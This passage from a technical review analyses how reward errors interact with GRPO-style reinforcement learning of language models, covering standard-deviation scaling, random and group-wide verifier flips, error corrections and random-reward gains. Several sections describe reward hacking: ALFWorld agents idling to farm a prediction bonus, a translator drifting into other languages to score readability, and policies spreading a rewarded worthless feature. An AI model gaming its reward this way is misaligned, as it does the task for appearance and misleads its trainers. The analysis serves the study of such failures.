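| 0.5 points | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 points | 0.002 | 0.46 |

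On this prompt, the policy learns to write lists as fast from a nearly neutral reward model as from a strongly biased one. Real scores also contain random error, which enlarges the denominator and weakens the effect of the preference. With random errors of standard deviation 0.1, the push from the 0.01-point preference falls to about 0.02, which is still ten times what it would be without the division.

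### How the division can bias random errors

Random errors can do harm on average once the trainer divides by the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that forecast events. The model reports a probability for each possible outcome, and its reward depends on the report and the actual outcome. The true reward of a report is its expected score, and the luck of the outcome adds a random error. This error averages zero for every report, but all the reports in a group share the same outcome, which affects them by different amounts.

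Mean-centring keeps the expected update pointing in the right direction. With the division, and in large groups, training treats outcome k as if its probability were proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε),

where q(k) is the outcome's probability given the evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of the group's scores if k happens, and ε is the small constant.

If an event has an 80% chance, the reward is based on squared error, and a forecaster's reports cluster around 0.8, a small change in the report alters the score four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that difference, so the unlikely outcome loses three-quarters of its relative weight. The odds that training pushes the reports towards rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. Once the reports reach 0.9, the target rises to 0.97. Because the target stays ahead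 of the reports, they drift towards certainty.

With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, dividing by the standard deviation made its probability scores worse but barely changed how often its top choice was correct. Overconfidence would have this effect, since it changes the stated probability but not which outcome the model ranks as most likely.

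### Image scores that barely differ

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) called the amplification of tiny score gaps "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight images for each. Images from the same prompt look alike, and reward models gave them nearly equal scores, which made the group's standard deviation small.

With the reward model HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores had the smaller spread within groups, and quality collapsed sooner with it. This fits the explanation, although the two reward models also have different biases.

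The proposed remedy replaces scores with a pairwise model's comparisons of every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues tested the results on 600 prompts, using Gemini-2.5-Pro to check whether each image matched its description.

| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
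| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 |

Win rates limit outliers, but they don't make groups of nearly equal images count for less. The argument for using them is that they spread out between 0 and 1, which gives a larger standard deviation and less amplification. But GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too, so if eight images are ranked without ties, the top one always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. With raw scores, an outlier's advantage could reach 2.65.

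Limiting outliers may still be useful, since converting UnifiedReward's own scores to win rates visibly reduced the darkening. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over training on UnifiedReward scores, and the rest came with a different judge. Randomly flipping 10% of the pairwise verdicts did limited harm, lowering the score from 69.5 to 67.9. The ablations don't include a run on the original scores without the division, which would have tested the explanation directly.

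### A bonus worth one per cent of the reward

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this kind of test on language-model agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps to finish a task and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure. Each group contained four attempts.

Wang added a bonus for predicting the next observation. At every step the agent predicted features such as its location and which objects it would see. With Φₜ for the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1, the bonus was

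0.1 (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁).

Over an episode, these bonuses add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last accuracy and the first. The total cannot exceed 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for success. If success is the true reward, the bonus is a very small systematic error of known size.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | Success over 140 games |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
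| GRPO with the bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, mean-centring only | 52.9% |
| No bonus, mean-centring only | 57.9% |
| GRPO with the bonus, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |

The bonus destroyed the policy only in combination with the division. Early in training, all four attempts at a task often fail, so their task rewards tie. What remains is the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. If the bonus dominates, each reward is a constant plus λsᵢ, where sᵢ is the accumulated change in prediction accuracy and λ is the bonus's coefficient, and the advantage is

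λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s).

The coefficient cancels, so making the bonus smaller does not help. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time, with no trend, and success ended at 0% or 1%. (Four responses could not normally produce an advantage above 1.73, but the software pooled the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 of them, before standardising.)

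The agents learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict. Their prediction accuracy reached 100%, and they used up all 50 steps without finishing the task. As success fell, every attempt failed in more of the groups, which gave the bonus more influence. Removing the division 70 steps after the collapse did not restore success, which stayed at zero in 11 further evaluations because the policy no longer had any successes to learn from.

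One control shows the difference between random and systematic error. Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers that had the same variance but that the agent could not influence. The success rate in evaluations during training fell from about 50% to 23%, but the policy did not collapse.

Training with the bonus also avoided collapse under RLOO, PPO and a version of REINFORCE++ that scales over the whole batch. It collapsed under GiGPO, which groups individual steps but still divides by the standard deviation within each group. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the bonus cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%, and mean-centring alone brought it back to 59.4%.

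Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each, and all use Qwen3 models. The three ordinary GRPO runs on ALFWorld ranged from 41% to 49%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.7% and 52.9%. The damage elsewhere will depend on how often true rewards tie and how easily a policy can influence the error.

### When several rewards are added together

Many pipelines add several rewards and standardise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the largest variance then dominates. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward k and the advantage is

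σₖ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dividing the total by a positive number does not change a correlation, and the paper proves the same result for Dr. GRPO. The addition causes the dominance, so removing the division won't cure it.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to translate English into Chinese using two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. Text in other languages could score well for readability, so the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and to 70.7% with Dr. GRPO.

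MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which reduced the share to 5.6%. Fixing the faulty reward with a large penalty for output that was not in Chinese worked even better, reducing the share to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO.

Standardising each reward separately gives them all equal weight, even one that barely varies and whose variation is mostly error. When Wang scaled the prediction bonus separately and capped its contribution, the policy did not collapse, but it reached only 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs, compared with 44.1% without a bonus.

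A reward's variance doesn't show how much of it is noise, either. Ichihara and colleagues also simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards, where the most variable reward was mostly noise. MO-GRPO learned faster because it scaled that reward down. If the most variable reward had been the most informative, the same scaling would have discarded information.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and keeping them fixed. This prevented reward hacking too, so the rewards needed comparable scales, but those scales didn't have to be recomputed for each group. A fixed scale also avoids magnifying small reward errors when a group's responses are tied. However, the mean and standard deviation can differ between domains, which they say makes learning unstable.

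### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to choose step sizes. If rewards are right-or-wrong and the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the rewards have variance p(1 − p). In their model, both the gradient of the expected reward and its curvature (how quickly the gradient changes) are at most proportional to this variance. The objective is therefore nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1, so a larger step is both safe and useful, and dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), makes the step larger.

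Dividing by the group's standard deviation provably changes the guaranteed speed of convergence by a factor of 5/2 times the average standard deviation, where a factor below 1 means faster convergence. The guarantee therefore improves only when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The average cannot exceed 0.5, and it is low when many prompts are very easy or very hard. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per prompt, a simplified policy and no interference between prompts. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

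Ge and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics with groups of eight responses. They subtracted the group mean in every run and changed only the denominator. Each figure is the average accuracy of three runs.

| Denominator | 1.5B model, easy school problems | 1.5B model, hard school problems | 1.5B model, competition problems | 7B model, its own training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
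| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

Dividing by the group standard deviation raised the smaller model's score by 2 to 4 points compared with no division, even though every method used the learning rate that worked best without division. The larger model showed no clear difference. It had solved 68% of its problems before training, which left few prompts to learn from, and those had similar success rates. In a single run on harder problems, the model trained with division ended training about 6 points ahead of the one trained without it on a separate competition test.

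These results come from a setting where the division can do little harm. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Learned scores have no such minimum standard deviation, and in the two-prompt example above, the division multiplies the weight of the tied group by almost 350 relative to the informative one. A small standard deviation usually marks a very easy or very hard prompt on a right-or-wrong task, but with learned scores it may mean that the responses are equally good and there is nothing to learn.

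### Dropping the division or sharing it across the batch

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) compares ten group methods. Six divide by the group's standard deviation, including the original GRPO and DAPO, a widely used variant. The other four, including Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO that DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model, do not.

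Dr. GRPO's advantage is linear in the scores, so small errors have small effects. Without the division by the standard deviation, it loses the larger steps on very easy and very hard prompts and the limit on the effect of very large errors. It also becomes sensitive to differences in scale between prompts. If a reward model's scores vary ten times as widely on poems as on summaries, poems will have ten times the weight, whether or not their quality varies more.

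AdamW, the optimiser used in most language-model training, limits how much Dr. GRPO can restore because it divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by the same constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant in AdamW's formula. Dropping GRPO's division therefore preserves the size of an error relative to other prompts and recent batches, but not its absolute size. If almost every group stayed tied for a long time, AdamW would gradually scale their errors back up. With a KL penalty, the absolute scale of the rewards also matters, because it sets the balance between reward and penalty.

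Batch-wide scaling, as in the second version of REINFORCE++, divides the centred rewards by one standard deviation for the whole batch. This cancels the reward model's overall scale but keeps a tied group's errors small relative to real differences on other prompts. In a batch of a thousand responses, a typical score barely affects the standard deviation, so each response's advantage is nearly linear in its score. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model did better with batch-wide scaling than with no scaling, but not as well as with the group's standard deviation.

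With a shared denominator, one extreme score can shrink every advantage in the batch, and a batch of mostly tied groups can have its errors inflated, much as GRPO inflates errors in a single tied group. For learned rewards, these risks are usually smaller than those of rescaling every group, because they require a rare outlier or an unusual batch, whereas GRPO can inflate errors on any single prompt whose responses are equally good. With an accurate checker, the modest gains from dividing by the group's standard deviation are a reasonable argument for keeping it.

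## Random errors in right-or-wrong rewards

A checker that marks responses right or wrong can make only two kinds of mistake. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and m its false-negative rate, the share of right responses it rejects. The errors are random if the checker accepts every wrong response with the same probability f and rejects every right one with the same probability m, whatever the response's length, format or wording.

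With r = 1 for a right response and r = 0 for a wrong one, the expected observed reward is

E[R | r] = f(1 − r) + (1 − m)r = f + Jr, where J = 1 − f − m.

A checker's discrimination, J, is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

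Putting the expected reward into the expected update gives

Cov(R, S) = Cov(f + Jr, S) = J Cov(r, S).

The constant f drops out like any shared error. With mean-centring alone, the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to J times its size.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the true rewards have standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)). The checker marks a share μ = f + Jp of responses as right, so the observed rewards have standard deviation σ_obs = √(μ(1 − μ)). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the GRPO gradient is then the error-free gradient multiplied by

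J σ / σ_obs.

If f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, then J = 0.7. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, σ is 0.500 and σ_obs is 0.497, and the signal falls to about 70% of its error-free value. On a prompt solved 5% of the time, σ is 0.22 and σ_obs is 0.34, and the signal falls to 45%. The drop is larger on the hard prompt because the errors make its scores vary more, so GRPO magnifies them less.

The formula assumes groups large enough to measure the standard deviation accurately. The extra loss is smaller in groups of eight, because even with a perfect checker, two-thirds of the groups on the 5% prompt have no right answer. Every answer in those groups gets the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to magnify.

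| Success rate | Mean-centring only | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 45% | 63% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 58% |

A weaker signal also requires more samples. GRPO's squared advantages sum to the same total whether or not the scores are right, so scoring errors shrink the signal but leave the noise in the update about as large. In large groups, an update as precise as one with error-free scores takes about 1/0.70² ≈ 2 times as many responses on the prompt solved half the time, and about 1/0.45² ≈ 5 times as many on the hard prompt.

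### Learning, drift or reversal

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) follows these updates over a whole training run. It treats a prompt as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among a few options, each a way of reasoning that leads to a right or a wrong answer.

In the simplest version there is one right option, chosen with probability p, and one wrong one. The expected advantage of the right option exceeds that of the wrong one by J/σ_obs. This gap moves the log-odds of the right option at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and each unit of log-odds changes p by another p(1 − p). With η for the learning rate,

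dp/dt = η (J / σ_obs) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so p rises towards 1 if J is positive and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is zero, p only drifts with sampling noise. A prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved for any J, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

When there are several right answers, J still determines whether the right answers as a group displace the wrong ones. Among the right answers, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the rest, even with a perfect checker.

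Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, errors slow training without changing where it ends ("rate, not fate"). Their estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps holds for prompts of middling difficulty, but their equations imply a much longer delay near the end of training. With a perfect checker, the remaining error rate eventually falls as 1/t², so cutting it tenfold requires training for about three times as long. With any false negatives, it falls as 1/t, and the same cut requires training for ten times as long.

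They tested the theory on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 10,239 training problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. Unit tests supplied the true result, and the trainer then flipped each response's score at random at the chosen rates. The model solved about 13% of the 594 validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, it solved the following shares:

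| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The runs clearly show the change of direction at J = 0 but, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, are too short to show that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy. The decline at negative J was also much larger than the theory suggests, since the model lost nearly all of its ability at J = −0.1 but gained only two or three points at J = 0.3. One possible cause is that a failing model writes longer responses, which hit the length limit and score zero. Those zeros act as additional false negatives and lower J further.

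At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their result on long-run speed, but that result implies the opposite, because the run with no false negatives should finish faster. The standard deviation in the equation better explains why false positives did more harm. With a success rate of 13%, σ_obs is 0.19 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 when all are false positives, so learning is slower with false positives. The difference in speed is a factor of 2.3 in very large groups and about 1.25 in groups of eight. When most responses are wrong, a false-positive rate of 70% corrupts most of the scores, while a false-negative rate of 70% affects few of them. The order reverses when the success rate is above one half, so false positives may do more harm only on hard prompts.

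### Why errors can lower the final accuracy

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors leave the policy at a strictly lower accuracy, which seems to contradict "rate, not fate". Their analysis includes a KL penalty with coefficient β. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model, whose success rate is p_ref:

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p_ref) + J / (β σ_obs).

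With a perfect checker the last term would be 1/(βσ). That is always larger, because

σ_obs² = J²σ² + p·m(1 − m) + (1 − p)·f(1 − f),

and the last two terms are the extra variance that the flips add. Errors weaken the reward's pull and leave the penalty as strong as before, so the balance point moves back towards the reference model. Rad and colleagues find the same thing when they add a KL penalty to their own equation. The two papers therefore agree once they make the same assumptions.

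A fixed training budget has a similar effect. If errors halve the speed of learning and the number of training steps stays the same, the policy ends at a lower accuracy than it would have without errors, even though more steps would have closed the gap.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured how random errors affect accuracy when training with Dr. GRPO, deciding independently for each response whether to flip its score. They sampled five responses per prompt and trained for ten passes through the data with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The first two rows below give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and the others on the harder MATH benchmark.

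| Policy | No errors | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 71.1% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | – | 39.7% | – | 34.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | – | 51.0% | – | 52.6% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | – | 39.5% | – | 24.9% | – |

The false-negative rate was always 10 points above the false-positive rate. On GSM8K, accuracy falls steadily with J. On MATH, the same errors lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 27 points but barely affected Llama-3.2-3B's, so J alone does not predict how much accuracy drops. Each figure comes from one run, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

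The KL penalty probably explains little of these losses. Under Dr. GRPO, the log-odds of success at the balance point are J/β higher than under the reference model. Even at J = 0.1, this difference is 10, which would raise a prompt's success rate from 1% to above 99%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the limited number of steps looks like the larger cause.

The set-up contributed too, because these runs omitted PPO's limit on update size. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring that limit raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0% at J = 0.7 and from 41.8% to 48.5% at J = 0.3. The test had no run with a perfect checker, so the limit may have helped for reasons unrelated to scoring errors.

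### Flipping one score or the whole group

A checker's mistakes on responses to the same prompt are often correlated. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, the checker misjudges every response whose score depends on that error. Researchers simulate this by flipping all the scores for a prompt at once.

It might seem that an error common to the whole group should cancel, as a shared error does. But a shared error adds the same amount to every score, while a flip takes a point from each right response and gives a point to each wrong one. Every reward R becomes 1 − R, the group mean becomes 1 − mean(R), and

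(1 − R) − (1 − mean(R)) = −(R − mean(R)).

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. Training on that group makes right answers less likely and wrong ones more likely.

If the trainer flips a share ρ of groups, the expected advantage is

(1 − ρ)A + ρ(−A) = (1 − 2ρ)A.

Here J is 1 − 2ρ, as it is when the trainer flips each response separately at the same rate. So with mean-centring alone, both kinds of flip give the same expected update.

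Under GRPO, flipping each response's score separately does more damage than flipping the whole group's scores together. A whole-group flip doesn't change the standard deviation, so the factor σ/σ_obs drops out. It also leaves tied groups tied. Suppose all eight responses to an easy prompt are right. Flipping the whole group gives eight zeros and no update, but flipping each score with a 10% chance breaks the tie 57% of the time. If just one score flips, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65, even though it is as good as the other seven.

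Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip on short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. They trained with GRPO on 374 problems and validated on 90 others with error-free tests. With 10% of results flipped, the final rewards were:

| What the trainer flips | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
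|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's result for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, errors confined to single responses did more harm than errors shared by the whole group. Many of these figures come from one or two runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

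In a larger set of runs on Qwen3-8B, flipping up to 20% of whole groups kept the average late reward within a point of the error-free 0.890, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two points. The reward dropped substantially at 40% and above. But the uncertainty is larger than the losses at 30% and below. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The trainer never flipped the 0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked code block, so even at J = 0 the model could learn something about format.

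Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance with PPO in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. To add errors, they flipped all the scores for a given question together. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.9% with correct scores and at 72.0% with scores flipped for 40% of questions, where J is only 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

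PPO is in one respect a harder test of tolerance to flipped rewards than GRPO, because its critic receives no information about which questions the trainer has flipped. Suppose every response to an easy question is right, but the flip turns all the scores to zero. The critic still predicts a high score, so every response gets a negative advantage. With GRPO's group baseline, every advantage would be zero.

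Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single responses barely counts as noise, since some right answers are still rewarded and training only slows down. The Python results conflict with this. Tolerance to flips also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated them much less well than Qwen, and Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although learning should only have slowed at J = 0.4.

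Natural errors probably fall between the two kinds of flip. Xin (2026), as cited by Gupta and Joshi, found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of it. A shared failure also doesn't necessarily reverse a group's rewards. If a checker rejects every right answer because of unfamiliar notation, and also rejects the wrong answers, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

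Plesner and colleagues work out this case by letting one random decision corrupt all the right answers in a group and another corrupt all the wrong ones. GRPO's advantages are then intact with probability (1 − f)(1 − m), reversed with probability fm, and zero otherwise. The average is

(1 − f)(1 − m) − fm = 1 − f − m,

which is J again. Two checkers with the same J can therefore give very different mixtures of intact, reversed and empty groups.

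### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a trainer can convert the observed reward into one that is right on average:

R̂ = (R − f) / J.

Since E[R | r] = f + Jr, the expected value of R̂ is r. El Mansouri and colleagues take this correction from earlier work on learning from mislabelled data. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, an accepted response scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, rather than 1 and 0.

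Under GRPO this changes nothing. Subtracting the mean removes f, and dividing by the standard deviation removes J, so the advantages are the same as before. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the denominator. They start from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the flips contributed:

Z = Var(R̂) − [ r̄·m(1 − m) + (1 − r̄)·f(1 − f) ] / J²,

where r̄ is the mean of the corrected rewards. On average Z equals the true variance. On the prompt solved 5% of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.238, flips account for 0.191 of it, and the remaining 0.0475 is p(1 − p). Dividing by √Z instead of the observed standard deviation restores the weight that GRPO would have given each prompt under perfect scoring.

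In small groups, Z is a rough estimate and can be negative, so the method sets a minimum value for it. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 2% and 39%, as in one of the reward models below, this minimum applies whenever four of the five responses in a group are accepted. The size of that group's advantages then depends on an arbitrary value.

Dr. GRPO needs no new denominator because the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. In the experiments, one pair of error rates applied to all prompts, so 1/J was constant and carried no information about which scores were wrong or which prompts had more errors. AdamW also largely cancels any constant factor, except in the balance between reward and KL penalty.

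Accuracy was nevertheless higher with the correction in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial errors, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. At J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B went from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect scores. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that these runs benefited from a relatively weaker KL penalty. A run with perfect scores and the same weaker penalty would have tested this.

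They also tried the method on existing reward models, turning positive scores into 1 and negative scores into 0. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the data and spoiled half of its correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs. The last two rows are for code, and the rest are for GSM8K.

| Policy and method | Reward model | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
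|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
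| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The GRPO gains of under three points are hard to distinguish from chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with rescaled rewards and the ordinary denominator, which by their own algebra should be identical to no correction. It scored 3.7 points lower than uncorrected GRPO with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. They take the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but since the two versions should have matched, the gap more likely reflects variation between runs.

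AceMath also has a higher J than the other mathematics model (0.59 against 0.46) and makes far fewer false positives. Yet before correction, every policy did worse with AceMath. If the errors were random, every policy would have done better with it. Either the spoiled answers gave a poor estimate of how the reward models judge a policy's own mistakes, or the reward models' errors depend on something in the response.

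Another method, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it estimated this rate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the answers the rule-based checker rejected. When the false negatives depended on format, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

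This correction failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The correction did not help even when the trainer supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked.

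The reason is that J differs between prompts. When the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts only the mistake that matches the reference. The true-positive rate on that prompt is zero, so J is negative if the policy sometimes makes that mistake. The same mistake is also rewarded every time the prompt comes up, whereas random flips change from one time to the next. A correction based on average error rates multiplies the advantages on all prompts by a positive number, so it cannot reverse their sign on prompts with wrong reference answers.

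In earlier work, training on answers that were supposedly all incorrect caused a loss of only about 5%, which made wrong labels look almost harmless. A post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) on Zhu and Kang's paper attributes the small loss to contamination, since many of the labels were actually right.

### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the response has J = 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

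Lv and colleagues tested a reward that ignored correctness but was not random. They picked 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "First I need to", and gave the model a small reward for each one it used. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, only slightly below the result with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. Accuracy later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning that the model had already learned in pre-training.

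That could explain why a reward for reasoning phrases works, but not why a random reward does, since a random reward favours no phrase over any other. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the limit on update size that GRPO inherits from PPO. Random advantages average zero, but the limit blocks some updates, so the remaining ones need not average zero. In their view, this strengthens the model's existing habits, such as Qwen2.5-Math's frequent use of code to reason, which suits these problems. The J analysis leaves this effect out because it assumes steps too small to reach the limit.

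Gupta and Joshi cite one group that disputes that explanation. The group calculated that the effect is too small to carry a useful signal. It also found gains on models outside the Qwen family, and it attributes the gains to the strength of the model. This fits *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic. Random rewards improved both models on some logic tasks that they could already do well, but did not meaningfully improve Llama on mathematics or either model on harder logic tasks.

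A third explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination explains why MATH-500 overstates the model's ability, but not how a random reward brings out the memorised answers.

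Random scores do not always help Qwen models either. Rad and colleagues saw a gain of only 0.6 points at J = 0 on Python problems, and Lv and colleagues saw training fail on mathematics. A gain on an old benchmark may have nothing to do with the reward, so Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a random-reward run, test more than one family of models, and use benchmarks newer than the models.

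## Errors the policy can learn to produce

An exploitable error depends on something the policy controls, so it can become more frequent during training. When an update reinforces responses that trigger the error, those responses become more common, and the next update has more of them to reinforce. Random errors occur at the same rate whatever the policy writes.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, except that it gives 1.5 to any response with a certain worthless feature. Call responses with the feature exploiting and all others honest. Exploiting responses have a true reward of 0, and honest ones are right half the time. If a share q of the policy's responses exploit the error, the average observed reward is

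1.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + q.

In a large group, the baseline is q. Subtracting it from each reward gives an advantage of 1 − q for an exploiting response, 0.5 − q for a correct honest one and −0.5 − q for a wrong honest one.

| Share exploiting | Baseline | Exploiting | Correct honest | Wrong honest | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 | +0.99 | +0.49 | −0.51 | 0.495 |
| 25% | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
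| 50% | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 1.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

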